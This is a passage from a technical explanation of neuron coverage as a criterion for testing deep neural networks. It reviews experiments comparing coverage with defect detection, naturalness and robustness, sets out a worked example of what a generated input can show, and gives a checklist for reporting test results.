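Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments described here. They modified two gradient attacks, PGD and C&W, to spread activity more evenly across the neurons, which raises coverage. They then generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and driving scenes. They measured coverage at four thresholds and compared it with three other qualities of a test suite:

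- *Defect detection* is the share of images that the network gets wrong after the attack.
- *Naturalness* combines two standard measures of how realistic images look. Harel-Canada and colleagues applied them only to the CIFAR-10 and driving suites, because they don't suit handwritten digits.
- *Output impartiality* is how evenly the network's predictions are spread over the possible labels.

If coverage is a good guide, all three should rise with it. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a correlation as strong if it was at least 0.7:

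| Quality | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Output impartiality | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong results for defect detection came from C&W on the same MNIST classifier. With PGD on that classifier, the correlations were between −0.18 and 0.14.

Impartiality falls because images of some digits switch on more neurons than others, so an attack can raise coverage by making every image more like those digits. In one MNIST suite, raising coverage by about 40% led the network to label 45% of the images as 8, the digit with the highest coverage to begin with.

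The experiment is stronger evidence against *maximising* coverage than against measuring it. The modified attacks had to increase coverage and change the label at the same time. The average success rate fell from 65% to 35% as Harel-Canada and colleagues increased the weight on coverage, but almost any competing objective might have caused some of that fall. They also didn't test inputs from linear programmes, which stay as close to the seed as possible and may look more natural. They warn against making neuron coverage the objective of test generation, but don't call it useless.

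Retraining gives similarly weak support for coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks with high coverage were not necessarily robust, and that retraining that raised coverage did not necessarily make them more robust. The coverage criteria correlated with one another, so using several may add less information than it seems to.

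Some evidence suggests that coverage-driven tools find a different kind of failure from gradient attacks. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), retraining on examples from gradient attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had exposed. This is a reason to run both kinds of search, even if the gradient attack finds more failures.

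### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about the purpose of coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers and lists the relationship between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that many studies have judged coverage by the wrong standard, because a set of adversarial examples needn't have higher coverage than a set of ordinary images. A single test that exposes a fault has low coverage, while a broad suite of ordinary cases can have high coverage and expose nothing. Kim and colleagues also point out that most studies use adversarial examples as their only faults, although developers also worry about coding errors, badly chosen settings and mistakes on ordinary inputs. They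 recommend comparing coverage criteria on a range of real or deliberately inserted faults.

Kim and colleagues mainly criticise *Neural Coverage* (NLC), a criterion from 2023 that measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. For a single neuron, NLC uses the variance of its outputs. If two tests give outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so a larger suite can have lower coverage. NLC's developers avoid this by ignoring tests that don't raise the total, but coverage then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same ImageNet images 20 times, the lowest coverage for one network was 10.42% below the highest.

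Adding or reordering tests can't reduce neuron coverage, because a neuron stays covered once any test has covered it. Neuron coverage also has a maximum of 100%, so a tester can use it to track progress.

In a recent experiment, *TESTNAV* applied four kinds of image corruption to Tiny-ImageNet photographs in all 1,296 combinations of strength, looking for those that reduced accuracy most for a given similarity to the original images. Neuron-based coverage measures did not reliably identify these combinations, so coverage was again a poor guide to the most important failures. However, the experiment corrupted whole datasets and did not search for the nearest input to a single seed.

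### Three claims that need different evidence

A generated input can support three quite different claims, and testers should keep them apart:

| Claim | Evidence needed | In the example network |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron switched | The sign of u when the network runs on the rounded input | Neuron 2 is on at (101, 103) |
| The network made a mistake | A label that differs from the correct one | (89, 115) gets label B, and a person confirms that A is correct |
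| No nearer mistake exists | A completed exact search or a valid lower bound | No stored input within 63 levels of the seed gets label B |

Switching a neuron matters because a test can't detect an error in the weight on a neuron's output if that output is zero. At the example's seed, neuron 2 is off, so score B would be the same if the weight on its output were 7,000 instead of 7. Low neuron coverage therefore indicates a gap in a test suite.

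High coverage doesn't show that the tests would catch errors. For neuron 2, the linear programme returns (0.395, 0.405), where the neuron's output is only 0.01. The label stays A until the weight on that output reaches 70, so the test would miss quite a large error. The output is this small because the programme looks for the nearest input, which activates the neuron only as strongly as the margin requires. With a margin of 0.08 instead of 0.01, the solver returns (0.36, 0.44). The label is still A, but a weight of 8.75 is enough to change it.

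Tests that pass today can therefore still be useful after someone retrains or edits the network. Kim and colleagues found some support for this using *mutants*, copies of a network with deliberately inserted faults. They made small adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 test images that did not change the labels the network gave them. The altered images detected 46 of the 101 mutants, slightly more than the 44 detected by the originals.

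A tester needs the correct label to show that the network made a mistake, and the oracle only estimates that label. The number of failed tests can also overstate the number of faults. Fifty failures from the same seed may all have one cause, and a tester could create fifty more by changing an irrelevant pixel.

Full coverage doesn't rule out a mistake closer to the seed than the one found. Ruling that out requires a lower bound on the distance from the seed to the nearest mistake. The bound holds only for the network, seed, norm and legal input range used to calculate it, so a retrained network needs a new bound.

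### What to report

A test report should record what happened to every target, including those that produced no test. DeepConcolic's published algorithm puts all failed requirements in one set, but an infeasible programme, a timeout and a rejected input mean different things. How the tester counts them also affects the failure rate. Suppose that out of 100 targets, 20 are infeasible, 10 time out and 10 produce inputs that are too far from any labelled input. If 6 of the remaining 60 tests are adversarial, the failure rate is 10% when calculated over valid tests but 6% when calculated over all targets.

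The following checklist includes entries for the example's closest label change:

| Item | What to state | Entry for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | The distance measure and, for L0, whether it counts pixels or channels | L-infinity |
| Units | The scale and the rounding rule | Brightness levels from 0 to 255, rounded to the nearest |
| Limit | The value of b, the reason for it and the labelled set | 76 levels (about 0.3), chosen for illustration, with only the seed in the set |
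| Network | The version and number format used for the final run | Original weights, 32-bit |
| Solver status | Optimal, feasible but not proved optimal, infeasible or out of time, with the tolerance and margin | Optimal, tolerance 10⁻⁶, no margin |
| Bound type | Whether each distance is an upper bound, a lower bound or both, before or after rounding | Both: exactly 64 levels after rounding |
| Timeouts | How many targets ran out of time, and the time limit | 0 of 1, limit 10 minutes |
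| Rejected inputs | How many failed each check | 0 of 1 |
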